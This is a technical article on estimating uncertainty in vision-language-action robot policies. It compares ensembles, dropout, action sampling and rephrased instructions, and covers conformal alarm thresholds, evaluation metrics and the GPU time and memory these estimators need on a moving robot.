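# Ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and rephrased instructions as uncertainty estimates for large robot policies

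## What does disagreement between versions of a robot policy measure?

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a robot policy built on a pretrained vision-language model. It turns camera images, a written instruction and the robot's own state (the position of its arm and gripper) into actions. VLAs have hundreds of millions to billions of parameters and learn mainly by imitating recordings of people steering a robot through a task. They can fail without warning, because in a scene unlike any in the recordings, a VLA still outputs a definite motion with no sign that it may be unreliable.

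A standard way to estimate a neural network's uncertainty is to run several versions of it, called members, on the same input and measure how far their outputs differ. The result for one observation is its disagreement score. The members can be separately fine-tuned copies of the policy, or a single copy with several small trained adapters. They can also come from running a single copy several times with different units randomly switched off, with randomly altered weights, or with the same instruction worded differently. These options differ widely in how much computation they need, and also in what varies between members, which determines what the score responds to.

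### What goes in and what comes out

SmolVLA is a small VLA often used in research on this question. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, by Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), describes its inputs as one image from a camera over the workspace, one from a camera on the wrist, the instruction and the robot's state. The policy outputs fifty actions at once, called an action chunk. Each action has seven numbers: three to move the gripper, three to turn it and one to open or close it. The robot need not carry out the whole chunk before calling the policy again. In the experiments in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Vision-Language-Action Models*, by Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, it executes 25 steps between calls. The time between two calls is the replanning interval.

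VLAs produce their chunks in three main ways, which *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) sets side by side.

Some policies write actions as tokens, the way a language model writes text. OpenVLA, for instance, uses one token for each dimension of the action. For each token, the network computes a probability for every entry in its action vocabulary, and the policy picks the most probable one. In *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Zollo and Zemel (2025) average the probabilities of the chosen tokens and treat the result as the policy's confidence. This gives a score between 0 and 1 without running the network again, though the score may not be reliable.

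Other policies regress the action directly. OpenVLA-OFT outputs one action chunk per observation, without probabilities, and its training penalises the absolute distance from the demonstrated action. *Physical AI* (2026) points out that this loss rewards predicting the median of the demonstrated actions, taken separately for each coordinate. If 60 of 100 demonstrators pass an obstacle on the left, the median is on the left. If the split is exactly even, every value between left and right has the same loss, including the one that runs into the obstacle.

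Flow-matching policies, such as SmolVLA, π0 and π0.5, turn random noise into a chunk. Training mixes a demonstrated chunk $x_1$ with a noise sample $x_0$ as $x_s = (1-s)x_0 + s x_1$, for a random $s$ between 0 and 1, and teaches the network to predict the velocity $x_1 - x_0$ from the mixture and the observation. To act, the policy starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted velocity in small steps (ten in SmolVLA) until it reaches a chunk. Different noise can lead to different chunks, so the policy can represent "left" and "right" as two separate groups of motions. It does not output a probability for the chunk it produces, and Römer, Seeliger and colleagues judge that calculating one directly takes too much computation for outputs with so many dimensions. A warning signal for regression and flow-matching policies therefore has to come from something other than token probabilities.

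### Two kinds of uncertainty

Outputs can vary because of epistemic or aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, and more relevant training data would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is spread inherent in the data, which more data does not remove. Keller and colleagues explain that, for a robot policy, epistemic uncertainty concerns which actions the demonstrations imply in a given situation. Aleatoric uncertainty arises when demonstrators solve a task in several valid ways, or when the outcome of a contact is partly chance. A robot should ask for help when there is a gap in its training, but it can take either route when both are good.

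A standard identity separates the two. Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, write it for an action $a$, an observation $x$ and the weights $\theta$ of a member:

$$\operatorname{Var}(a \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\operatorname{Var}(a \mid x, \theta)\big] + \operatorname{Var}_\theta\big[\mathbb{E}(a \mid x, \theta)\big]$$

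The first term on the right is the aleatoric part, which is the variance within each member, averaged over members. The other term is the epistemic part, which is the variance of the members' mean actions.

Suppose a robot must reach past a bottle to a cup, and its policy is an ensemble with two members. An action of −1 means passing the bottle on the left, +1 means passing it on the right, and 0 means hitting it.

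| | Both members go left or right, half the time each | One member always goes left, the other always right |
|---|---|---|
| Mean action of each member | 0 and 0 | −1 and +1 |
| Mean variance within members | 1 | 0 |
| Variance of the members' means | 0 | 1 |
| Total variance | 1 | 1 |

If one pools both members' actions, the two columns look identical, with half the actions going left and half going right. One can tell the columns apart only by tracking which member produced each action. In the left column, the demonstrators went round the bottle both ways, and both members learned to do the same. In the right column, the training data did not determine which way to go, and each member went to a different side.

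Römer, Seeliger and colleagues start from a version of the same idea that uses entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. They take the entropy of the pooled distribution and subtract the average entropy of the members:

$$I(a, \theta \mid x) = H\big[p(a \mid x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H[p(a \mid x, \theta)]\big]$$

This difference is the mutual information between the action and the weights, which is how much one would learn about the action by finding out which member had produced it. In the left column, the pooled entropy and each member's entropy are both 1 bit, so the difference is 0. In the right column, the pooled entropy is 1 bit but each member's entropy is 0, so the difference is 1 bit.

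The variance formula and mutual information can give different results. Suppose one member goes left or right with equal chance and the other always drives into the bottle. Both mean actions are 0, so the variance formula gives zero epistemic uncertainty. The pooled entropy is 1.5 bits and the average member entropy is 0.5 bits, so the mutual information is 1 bit. A score that compares only mean actions cannot detect this disagreement, which is a good reason to compare whole distributions. For flow-matching policies, Römer, Seeliger and colleagues do this by comparing the members' velocity fields, and they call the resulting score velocity-field disagreement.

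Both formulas average over all the weights that the training data leave plausible. Nobody can compute that average exactly for a network of this size, so a few members are used to approximate it, which can make epistemic uncertainty look too low or too high. Keller and colleagues warn that members often converge to similar functions, in which case they agree even where the data are thin. The spread among members can also follow noise in the data more closely than it follows missing data. For example, if the demonstrations for a regression policy split evenly between left and right, two members may settle on quite different points between the two because both points give the same loss. Each member outputs a single action, so the variance within members is zero and the formula counts the whole difference as epistemic, even though more demonstrations with the same even split would not remove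 it.

### Sampling one policy is not comparing several

A flow-matching policy can produce different action chunks from a single set of weights when its random noise changes. Action sampling draws several of these chunks and measures their spread, so it doesn't need a second ensemble member.

In the formula above, however, action sampling estimates the variance inside one member, which is part of the aleatoric term. It gives no information about the other term, because the weights never change. For the bottle, it gives a variance of 1 when both routes are fine and 0 when the policy always picks a side that an equally well-trained policy would avoid. An alarm based on this variance would stop the robot in the first case, which is harmless, but not in the second, where the right choice is in doubt.

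Part of this trouble comes from using variance. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues proposed a better measure of spread, action-chunk entropy (ACE). They draw a batch of chunks and, for each future step, lay a grid over the predicted gripper positions, find the share $p_c$ of chunks in each cell $c$, and compute the entropy $-\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$. ACE is the sum of these entropies over the steps.

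If five of ten chunks pass the bottle at −1 and the other five at +1, the variance is 1 and the entropy, with two occupied cells, is 1 bit. If the ten chunks scatter evenly from −1 to +1, each in its own cell, the variance drops to about 0.41 while the entropy rises to 3.3 bits. By variance, a clean choice between two routes is more uncertain than aimless scatter. Entropy reverses that order, which is surely correct for a robot.

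ACE is still computed from only one set of weights. It is zero for a policy that always goes left, even if the choice of left is arbitrary. Keller and colleagues therefore class it as mainly aleatoric. Researchers use these terms loosely: Römer, Seeliger and colleagues write in their main text that the entropy of one policy's actions mixes the two kinds of uncertainty, then introduce ACE in their appendix as an estimate of the epistemic kind. ACE can still be useful as an alarm. Keller and colleagues grant that the spread a network has learned can become unreliable away from its training data, so a one-policy score may happen to rise in unfamiliar scenes, although nothing in its design guarantees this.

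When the weights do vary, random noise can add disagreement that has nothing to do with them. If the two members that both allow left and right each draw their own noise, they will end up on opposite sides of the bottle half the time. The comparison methods in Römer, Seeliger and colleagues include a score with this problem, which is the mean distance between chunks that the members generate independently. For the bottle, the score is 2 when one member always goes left and the other always goes right. It is 1 when both members allow both sides, though the correct epistemic score in that case is 0.

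Lee and Har therefore give every member the same noise sample $z_0$. For each number in each action of the chunk they take the variance across members, and then they average:

$$u_t = \operatorname{mean}_{i,j}\Big(\operatorname{Var}_k\big[a^{(k)}_{i,j}\big]\Big)$$

Here $k$ indexes the members, $i$ the actions in the chunk and $j$ the numbers in each action, while $t$ is the time at which the policy is called. Giving every member the same noise suits flow matching well because the ideal velocity at any point depends only on the data. It is the average of $x_1 - x_0$ over all pairs of noise and demonstration that pass through that point. Two members that had learned the data perfectly would therefore map the same noise to the same chunk. Real members learn it imperfectly, and for noise near the boundary between going left and going right, a slight difference in weights can send them to opposite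 sides. The score therefore includes some aleatoric spread even when the noise is equal.

### LIBERO, LIBERO-PRO and errors that all members share

Most of the evidence on these scores comes from simulation. *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) contains 130 simulated manipulation tasks, each with a written instruction and 50 demonstrations by human operators. Three suites of ten tasks each vary the spatial arrangement (Spatial), the objects (Object) or the goal (Goal). The other hundred tasks mix these variations, and ten long ones form a suite called LIBERO-10 or LIBERO-Long.

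LIBERO was designed as a benchmark for lifelong learning. Researchers now mostly use it to rank vision-language-action models (VLAs), but scores are already so high that it can barely separate them. The policy in *Dual-Source Latent Memory Weaving for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) averages 97.6%. The test tasks are the training tasks with slightly different starting positions. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) changed the objects, their positions, the wording, the task or the surroundings, and found that policies with more than 90% success on the original could fall to zero. When objects were moved in the Goal suite, π0.5 still succeeded in 38% of attempts, while OpenVLA and π0 never did. These changed tasks are useful for studying failure detection because they produce failures on which to test a detector.

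Disagreement measures how loosely the training data constrain the action. It can be low even when the action is wrong, because the data can strongly favor a wrong action. When Zhou and colleagues removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, the policy reached for the place where the bottle usually stood and closed its gripper on air. When they replaced the instruction with a string of random letters, it made almost the same motion as before. If two ensemble members trained on the same demonstrations both had this habit, they would reach for the same empty spot, and their disagreement score would be close to zero.

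A success rate also depends on the settings used to run the policy. According to *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026), executing ten actions per call instead of each model's default number raised the standard LIBERO score of five out of six models. Because the replanning interval changes which attempts fail, failure-detection figures describe a policy and its settings together.

### From a score to an alarm

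A rollout is one complete attempt at a task. Each call during a rollout produces a disagreement score, and someone has to decide how high a score must be to stop the robot. Lee and Har use a typical procedure.

Römer, Kobras and colleagues average the last five readings so that one odd frame does not set off the alarm. Their π0.5 policy executes ten actions per call, so the average covers roughly the last fifty actions. When they used single readings instead, their detectors flagged most successful rollouts as failures. A running total over the whole rollout raised the alarm late, and it worked largely because failed rollouts last longer than successful ones.

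Next, Lee and Har reduce each rollout to one number, the highest windowed average it reached. (This number is not entirely free of the length problem either. A rollout that runs to the time limit has more chances to produce a high reading.) They collect these maxima from successful rollouts under familiar conditions and set the alarm level from them by split conformal prediction. With $N$ calibration rollouts and a permitted false-alarm rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest maximum, where

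$$k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

For 50 calibration rollouts and a 5% limit on false alarms, $51 \times 0.95 = 48.45$, which rounds up to 49, so the threshold is the 49th smallest score, or the second largest. If a new successful rollout comes from the same conditions, its score is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the 49th calibration score only if it lands in one of the top two places, which has a probability of 2/51, or 3.9%. With the 48th score as the threshold, the probability would be 3/51, or 5.9%, which is above the 5% limit.

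A finite threshold with a 5% false-alarm rate requires at least 19 rollouts, so ten are not enough. With ten, the formula gives $11 \times 0.95 = 10.45$, which rounds up to 11, but there is no 11th smallest score among ten. Only an infinite threshold would guarantee the 5% rate, and then the alarm would never sound. If the threshold were the largest of the ten scores, a new successful rollout would still have a 1-in-11 (9.1%) chance of exceeding it.

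Römer, Seeliger and colleagues calibrate with ten successful rollouts per task, using a conformal band, which is a threshold that changes over the course of the rollout. They average their results over ten confidence levels from 90% to 99%. With ten rollouts, plain split conformal prediction would have given a finite threshold only at 90%. The band is subject to the same kind of limit because its width also comes from ranking calibration rollouts. It ranks fewer than ten, since the rest are used to estimate the average curve. Ten rollouts therefore cannot guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, and the actual rate has to be measured.

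Even with 50 rollouts, the guarantee covers only successful rollouts under the calibration conditions. It does not ensure that the alarm will catch failures, because that would require examples of failures. It also no longer holds under distribution shift, when the robot meets situations that differ from those in calibration, so Lee and Har treat performance on LIBERO-PRO as an empirical question. The 3.9% is an average over all possible calibration sets. By a binomial calculation, about 28% of 50-rollout sets would give a threshold with a true false-alarm rate above 5%.

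### How to grade the alarm

The most common metric, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failed rollout scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If two failures score 5 and 3, and three successes score 4, 2 and 1, the failure scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

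Balanced accuracy measures how well the alarm performs at its actual threshold. It averages the share of failures that set off the alarm and the share of successes that do not. Ordinary accuracy can make a useless detector look good when failures are rare. In one of Lee and Har's LIBERO-PRO suites, the policy succeeded in 97.8% of 500 rollouts, so an alarm that never sounds would have an accuracy of 97.8% but a balanced accuracy of 0.5. Any AUROC computed from that suite depends on only 11 failures.

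Detection time is how far into a failed rollout the alarm first sounds. Lee and Har express it as a percentage of the rollout's length, so an alarm at the 20th of 40 calls scores 50. Only detected failures count, so an alarm that goes off at the start of every rollout would have a perfect detection time. Lee and Har therefore exclude from their average any suite in which the detector recognises fewer than 40% of either the failures or the successes.

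Expected calibration error (ECE) is another measure for policies that report a confidence. Zollo and Zemel sort rollouts by stated confidence, divide them into bins of equal size and take the gap between mean confidence and actual success rate in each bin. ECE is the average gap, weighted by bin size. If one of two bins has a mean confidence of 0.9 and a success rate of 70%, and the other has a mean confidence of 0.6 and a success rate of 50%, the ECE is 0.15.

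A good ECE does not imply a good AUROC. A policy that succeeds in 70% of its rollouts and predicts a 0.7 chance of success before each one has an ECE of zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 because failures and successes get the same score. A disagreement score may rank failures well above successes and still have no ECE, because a variance of 0.3 is not a probability until someone has fitted it to the outcomes of real rollouts.

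## How much time and memory can an uncertainty estimate take on a moving robot?

A disagreement score needs several outputs where the robot needs only one, and a single GPU usually has to compute them all. Experiments in simulation hide this extra computing time. *Beyond LLM Serving* (Jung, Moon and colleagues, 2026) points out that a simulator can pause while the policy computes, whereas time keeps passing for a real robot. Lee and Har tested their scores on a real arm, but they computed them offline from stored inputs, so the arm never had to wait for one. They acknowledge that the extra passes take time but don't report how much.

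### Control frequency, policy calls and scores

The control frequency is how often the robot takes the next action from its chunk. *Where Is VLA Inference Time Spent?* (Waseem and Hassan, 2026) assumes 20 Hz, or one action every 50 ms. Jung and colleagues put it at about 30 Hz for tasks with a lot of contact. The robot's motors can accept commands at up to 1,000 Hz (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Accelerating VLA Inference with Perturbation Informed Execution*), but the policy does not have to run that fast.

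The rate of policy calls equals the control frequency divided by the number of actions the robot executes from each chunk, so a robot that executes ten actions per chunk at 20 Hz makes two calls per second.

How often the robot needs an uncertainty score depends on what the score is for. An alarm that should stop the arm before it knocks over a glass may need a score at every policy call, while a robot that decides before it starts whether to ask for help needs only one per rollout.

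Action throughput is higher than the call rate when a policy produces several actions per call. A policy that produces ten actions in 75 ms has a throughput of 133 actions per second, but it can make only 13 calls per second. *PearlVLA* (2026) reports throughput in this way and adds that it is not the rate of policy calls. The time an ensemble takes depends on the 75 ms call time.

### How asynchronous inference loosens the limit

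If the robot waits for each new chunk, it stands still for the length of every call. Asynchronous inference avoids the pause by requesting the next chunk while the robot still has actions left. If $A_r$ actions remain and each lasts one control period $\Delta$, the call can take up to

$$B = A_r \Delta$$

before the robot runs out. Waseem and Hassan follow the scheduler of LeRobot, an open-source library for robot learning, and send the request when roughly half the chunk remains. With a chunk of ten, four actions are left to bridge the gap, which gives the policy 200 ms at 20 Hz. OpenVLA produces one action at a time and has only 50 ms.

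Requesting the next chunk earlier would leave more time to run an ensemble, but the chunk would then be based on an older image, which can lower the robot's success rate. Jung and colleagues tested this in 43,200 simulated rollouts, using timings from real hardware. Their policies requested the next chunk when 10%, 25% or 50% of the current one was left. On an RTX 4090, a desktop GPU, going from 10% to 50% lowered the success rates of π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT by 15 to 20 percentage points. The drop was 31 to 49 points for GR00T N1.6, a flow-matching policy from NVIDIA, and Cosmos-Policy, which adapts a video-generation model.

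### How long one call takes

Waseem and Hassan timed seven VLAs on four GPUs. The table gives times in milliseconds per call for five of the policies on an H100 (a data-centre GPU), an RTX 4090 and a Jetson Thor (a computer built for robots). The number before each arrow is for ordinary PyTorch, where the CPU launches every GPU operation separately. The number after it is for an optimised version, which replays a recorded sequence of launches or compiles some or all of the policy into fewer operations. Values marked ≈ are calculated from the paper's fitted time per flow-matching step.

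| Policy | Actions used per call | H100 | RTX 4090 | Jetson Thor | Time allowed at 20 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 1 | 104 → 75 | 211 → 142 | 445 → 445 | 50 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 8 | 42 → 34 | 102 → 78 | 181 → 177 | 150 |
| π0.5 | 10 | 112 → 34 | 250 → 55 | 208 → 116 | 200 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 16 | 75 → ≈44 | ≈160 → ≈84 | 149 → 188 | 350 |
| SmolVLA | 50 | 208 → ≈54 | ≈425 → ≈81 | 308 → 82 | 1,200 |

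The last column shows how much room there is for extra members. If the score must be ready at the same time as the new chunk, the RTX 4090 has time for one complete call of OpenVLA-OFT, three of π0.5, four of GR00T N1.7 and fourteen of SmolVLA. On the Thor, the numbers are zero, one, two and fourteen. OpenVLA misses its limit on all three machines even without an ensemble.

A small policy can be slower than a large one. SmolVLA's language model has half a billion parameters and OpenVLA-OFT's has seven billion, yet without optimisation SmolVLA takes five times as long on the H100. One SmolVLA call consists of about 26,000 small GPU operations, and the GPU keeps waiting for the CPU to launch the next one. Compiling the flow-matching step removes most of that waiting. But compilation can also make a policy slower, as it did for GR00T N1.7 on the Thor, where the compiled version spent more time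 copying and converting data.

Software settings and the number of cameras can affect latency as much as the hardware does. *Faster and Better?* (2026) reports 314 ms for π0.5 on an RTX 4090 with three cameras and no compilation, nearly six times the optimised figure in the table. Waseem and Hassan checked 25 papers on faster VLAs and found only one that states how both the original and the faster version were run. Without this information, a latency figure is little use for planning an ensemble.

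The times in the table also exclude image preprocessing and network delay. Jung and colleagues measured the full round-trip time between a simulated robot and a server with an RTX 4090. For compiled π0.5, the slowest round trip in each rollout averaged 136 ms.

Some newer policies need no more compute than older ones. *TurboVLA* (2026) describes one that runs at 32 Hz on an RTX 4090, or about 31 ms per call. Five calls in a row would take about 156 ms.

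### A worked example with a 75 ms call

*VLAFlow* (2026) gives a median call time of 74.5 ms for the MindPI policy on an RTX 5090. At 75 ms per call, five sequential calls take 375 ms. If a robot executes ten actions from each chunk at 20 Hz, those actions last 500 ms, so five calls fit into the replanning interval. At 50 Hz, ten actions last 200 ms, which is enough time for two calls (150 ms) but not five.

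This assumes that the robot may start on a new chunk before its score is ready. The first call supplies the actions, and the other four run while the robot moves. If the robot must not execute a chunk before the score is ready, all five calls have to finish before the old actions run out. With four actions left, the robot has 200 ms at 20 Hz and 80 ms at 50 Hz. Five calls take too long at either rate, and two calls are fast enough only at 20 Hz.

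A single call would have 5 ms to spare at 50 Hz, which is too little. MindPI's mean time is 81 ms, although 95% of its calls finish within about 78 ms, so a few of the 100 timed calls must have taken far longer than the rest. The time budget for an ensemble should therefore include a margin for slow calls, which are more likely in five consecutive calls than in one.

### When a batch of members is nearly free

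Members need not repeat the whole call. Let $S$ be the time for the stages that all members share and $R$ the time for the stages that each member has to repeat. Then $K$ members, one after another, take

$$T_{\text{serial}} = S + KR$$

MindPI's vision-language model takes about 45 ms, and its action head, which turns the model's internal representation into actions, takes about 32 ms. Five action samples can share one run of the vision-language model, so they take about 45 + 5 × 32 = 205 ms instead of 5 × (45 + 32) = 385 ms.

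If each of the $K$ ensemble members runs on its own GPU, the time per estimate falls to that of the slowest member, plus the time to send out the images and collect the results. The robot then has to carry $K$ GPUs or reach them over a network.

A single GPU can also process several members as one batch. Whether this saves time depends on whether memory or arithmetic is the bottleneck. To apply a weight matrix, the GPU has to read it from memory and multiply it with the input, and the slower of these two steps sets the time. For a matrix with $n$ parameters of two bytes each, and $M$ tokens per member, the time is roughly

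$$t_{\text{batch}} = \max\left(\frac{2n}{W},\ \frac{2nKM}{C}\right)$$

where $W$ is the number of bytes the GPU can read per second and $C$ the number of arithmetic operations it can do per second. Extra members are nearly free until $KM$, the total number of tokens, reaches $C/W$. Waseem and Hassan measured this ratio at 152 for the H100, 163 for the RTX 4090 and 605 for the Thor, whose memory is slow for its computing power.

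In π0.5, the action head processes about ten tokens, one per action, so five members process about fifty, well below the ratio on all three machines. The prefix, which holds the images and the instruction, has 712 tokens. That is above the ratio even for one member, so five prefixes take about five times as long as one. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026) finds the same division for π0. Memory limits the action head on all the hardware studied, while arithmetic limits the vision encoder and language model on most GPUs but not on the Thor.

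*SAFE* (2025), a paper on failure detection, reports that π0 took only 1.52 times as long to generate ten action chunks as to generate one on an RTX 3090. For π0-FAST, which generates its actions as tokens, the factor was 2.21. Lee and colleagues also sample several chunks from one shared prefix. On a Jetson Orin, an older robot computer, they stop at six because the action heads they tested are then close to the computer's arithmetic limit. On the Thor they stop at ten, because beyond that the intermediate results the GPU has to move begin to add time. The formula leaves out these results and so allows more than twenty.

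When every member of a batch has its own prefix, the benefit of batching depends on the model. Waseem and Hassan estimated how many robots one server could supply with actions if each robot sent its own images. Batching raised the number from 8 to 83 for compiled SmolVLA on an RTX 4090, but only from 3 to 4 for compiled π0.5. SmolVLA has only 149 prefix tokens, and its long action chunks leave 1.2 seconds for a batch to finish.

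None of this helps separately fine-tuned policies. The formula includes only one read of the weights because every member uses the same matrix. Five fine-tuned copies have different matrices, so the GPU has to read all five. On the Thor, which reads 253 GB per second, one pass over 14 GB of weights takes at least 55 ms, and five take at least 277 ms. Adapters and random low-rank changes keep the large matrix in common and add a small product for each member, so the members can share the read unless the software merges each product into a separate copy of the matrix.

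### What each estimator has to repeat

Every computation after the first difference between two members has to run once per member, so the time and memory an estimator needs depend largely on where it introduces that difference.

| Estimator | Vision encoder | Language-model prefix | Action head or action tokens | Full copies of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action sampling | once | once | K times | 1 |
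| Separately fine-tuned policies | K times | K times | K times | K |
| LoRA adapters in the action head only | once | once | K times | 1 |
| LoRA adapters in the language model | once | K times, from the first adapted layer | K times | 1 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | K times if it contains active dropout | K times from the first active dropout layer | K times | 1 |
| Random low-rank changes in π0.5 (Lee and Har) | once | K times, from the second layer | K times | 1 |
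| Random low-rank changes in OpenVLA-OFT (Lee and Har) | K times | K times | K times | 1 |
| Rephrased instructions | once | K times, or only the text | K times | 1 |

Repeating only the action head adds little time in some policies and much more in others. Jung and colleagues found that OpenVLA-OFT's action head takes 0.6 ms on an RTX 4090, while the rest of the network accounts for 99% of the call. Using five different action heads would add less than 3 ms, but they would all receive the same internal representation, so differences between their outputs could not reflect different interpretations of the image. Lee and Har instead change the weights of OpenVLA-OFT's vision encoders, which captures those differences but requires nearly the whole call to run again. The action head takes a larger share of the time in flow-matching policies. *vla.cpp* (2026) reports that it takes about half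 the time in SmolVLA and GR00T N1.6 and a quarter in π0.

The computation needed for rephrased instructions depends on which tokens can influence which. Under causal attention, each token draws only on the tokens before it. If the images come first, their intermediate results are the same for every wording, so the policy can cache them and process only the new text. If image and text tokens influence each other, a new wording also changes the intermediate results for the image tokens, and the policy has to process the whole prefix again.

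π0.5 belongs to the second group. Waseem and Hassan report that it uses a prefix mask, which allows attention in both directions within the prefix. OpenVLA-OFT uses full self-attention, according to Jung and colleagues, so its cache is not reusable either. For SmolVLA, there is indirect evidence in an experiment by Keller and colleagues. They tried to recognise strongly paraphrased instructions from the camera tokens alone. Before the tokens mixed with the text, the AUROC was exactly 0.50, as it must be. Afterwards it was 0.53 for one camera and 0.55 for the other. That is useless for detection, but it means that the wording had changed the camera tokens, so a cache from another wording would be at best an approximation.

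OpenVLA generates its action tokens one after another with Llama 2, a causal language model, so several wordings of an instruction can share the cache for the image tokens if these come before the instruction. Jung and colleagues timed the stages of a 210 ms call on an RTX 4090: 16 ms for the vision encoder, 43.5 ms for the prefix, 141 ms for generating the remaining action tokens and 9 ms for everything else. Five separate calls, one per wording, would take 1,048 ms. Running the five wordings as a batch would take roughly 385 ms. Generating tokens is limited by memory, so that stage should take little longer for five wordings than for one, but the prefix is limited mostly by arithmetic and would take about five times as long. Of the 291 prefix tokens, 256 come from the image. Reusing their cache would leave only 35 new tokens per wording and reduce the total to about 230 ms.

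Rewording an instruction can also cause delays, because optimised versions of a policy often work only for inputs of a fixed size, and wordings vary in length. Jung and colleagues had to run OpenVLA-OFT on every task instruction in advance so that a compiled version for each length was ready. Waseem and Hassan found that the first compiled call of this policy can take more than a minute on the Thor. A robot should therefore not generate new wordings while it is moving, unless the software pads them all to the same length.

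### Memory

A policy with 7 billion parameters at 2 bytes each needs 14 GB for its weights alone. Five separately fine-tuned copies need 70 GB. An RTX 4090 has 24 GB, enough for one copy. A Jetson AGX Orin has 64 GB, which the CPU and GPU share, so it could hold four copies at most. A Jetson Thor has 128 GB and could hold all five, but would run them slowly because of its slow memory.

Estimators that share one set of weights need far less memory. LoRA adapters add only small matrices, and a batch adds mainly intermediate results. Waseem and Hassan measured the memory used by recorded launch sequences with a batch of eight. For OpenVLA-OFT and LLaVA-VLA, which both have 7 billion parameters, four sequences, each for a different number of image tokens, took 11 to 13 GB on top of the weights. That is about 3 GB per sequence, whereas seven more copies of the weights would take 98 GB.

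Separate copies are less of a problem for very small policies. *TurboVLA* needs less than 1 GB of GPU memory, so five copies would fit into 5 GB.

### Scoring only some of the calls

A slow estimator can still be practical if it runs less often. Keller and colleagues score only the starting scene when they decide whether to request a demonstration or hand the task to a stronger policy. Comparing the velocity fields of two policies took 38.8 GPU-minutes for 500 scenes, or 4.7 seconds each, which is tolerable before the robot moves but far too slow at every policy call.

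During a rollout, the robot can run the estimator on every second or third call. This lowers the average load, but a call that includes the estimator takes as long as before. It may be better to store one observation and spread the members over several intervals. In the 50 Hz example, each 200 ms interval has room for the robot's own call and one extra member. The robot's own call on the stored observation serves as the first member, and the other four run one per interval. The score is complete 750 ms after the camera took the picture, and the robot never has to wait. If the extra members run as a batch instead, the software may have to keep separate recorded launch sequences for single calls and the batch.

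Slow scoring delays the alarm, and averaging the scores delays it further. Suppose the score is normally 1, rises to 3 when an object slips, and sets off the alarm when the average of the last five scores exceeds 2. The average is 1.8 after two high scores and 2.2 after three, so the alarm goes off at the third. If the robot calls its policy every 500 ms and scores every call, taking 375 ms per score, the alarm comes 1.4 to 1.9 seconds after the slip. If it scores only every third call, the delay is 3.4 to 4.9 seconds, and a gripper moving at 10 cm per second would travel up to 49 cm in that time. Averaging fewer scores would speed up the alarm but could cause more false alarms.

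The calibration rollouts have to follow the same scoring schedule as the robot, because a robot that takes fewer readings has fewer chances to reach a high average. If engineers set the threshold from rollouts scored at every call but the robot scores only every third call, the threshold will tend to be too high, and the robot will miss failures it would otherwise have caught.

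## What do separately fine-tuned policies reveal when they disagree?

Researchers had long combined several networks to make predictions more accurate. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2017) say they were the first to study whether such a group is also useful for estimating uncertainty. Each network in a deep ensemble starts from its own random weights and is trained on the data in its own order, so the method requires little more than repeated training.

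Römer, Seeliger and colleagues call pretraining several VLAs for an ensemble prohibitively expensive, though they give no figure. Their June 2026 study instead fine-tunes one pretrained policy several times on the same demonstrations, shuffled differently each time. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026) extended the study in October to larger policies and a real robot arm.

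### Can members with the same pretraining differ enough?

With this workaround, all members start from the same pretrained weights instead of different random ones, so they can differ only because of the order of the demonstrations and the random noise used in training. Errors from pretraining can therefore survive in every member. If the pretrained vision encoder cannot distinguish a full bottle from an empty one, and fine-tuning does not correct this, the members will agree on how to lift both.

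Römer and colleagues think the members differ enough because the disagreement between only two of them ranks tasks well by difficulty, which they take as a sign that the members have not collapsed into one solution. This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because a ranking stays the same if every score is divided by a hundred. Two nearly identical members could also rank tasks well, as long as their tiny differences were larger on harder tasks. The result shows that the differences are informative, but not that they are as large as the real uncertainty about the weights.

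That is enough for many uses. An alarm, for example, needs only a score that is higher before failures, because engineers set the threshold from the scores themselves. But anyone who wants to read the score as an amount of uncertainty also needs to know how much spread the workaround loses. A comparison with separately pretrained VLAs would show this, but the cost of pretraining makes that comparison difficult too.

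The length of fine-tuning probably also affects how much the members disagree. In these experiments, each member received 30,000 updates on a varied set of demonstrations. Members fine-tuned briefly on a few dozen demonstrations would have less opportunity to diverge.

### From mutual information to velocity fields

Velocity-field disagreement (VFD) starts from the mutual information between the action and the weights. In this derivation $o$ stands for the observation, because $x_s$ already stands for an action chunk that is still partly noise. Mutual information can be written as an average distance between each member and the pool of all members:

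$$I(a, \theta \mid o) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(a \mid o, \theta)\,\|\,p(a \mid o)\big)\Big]$$

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim p}[\log p(a) - \log q(a)]$. It is zero when $p$ and $q$ are the same, and large when $q$ gives little probability to actions that are common under $p$. If one member always passes the bottle on the left and the other always on the right, the first gives "left" a probability of 1 and the pool gives it 1/2, so the divergence is $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit. The other member is also 1 bit from the pool, so the average is 1 bit, which matches the entropy formula.

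**Replacing the pool with pairs.** The pool is awkward for flow-matching policies. No single network produces its velocity field, and computing that field from the members would require their probability densities. Römer and colleagues therefore use the fact that the KL divergence is convex in its second argument, so the divergence from an average is at most the average of the divergences. With $M$ members, this gives

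$$I(a, \theta \mid o) \lesssim \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i,j=1}^{M} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p^i\,\|\,p^j\big)$$

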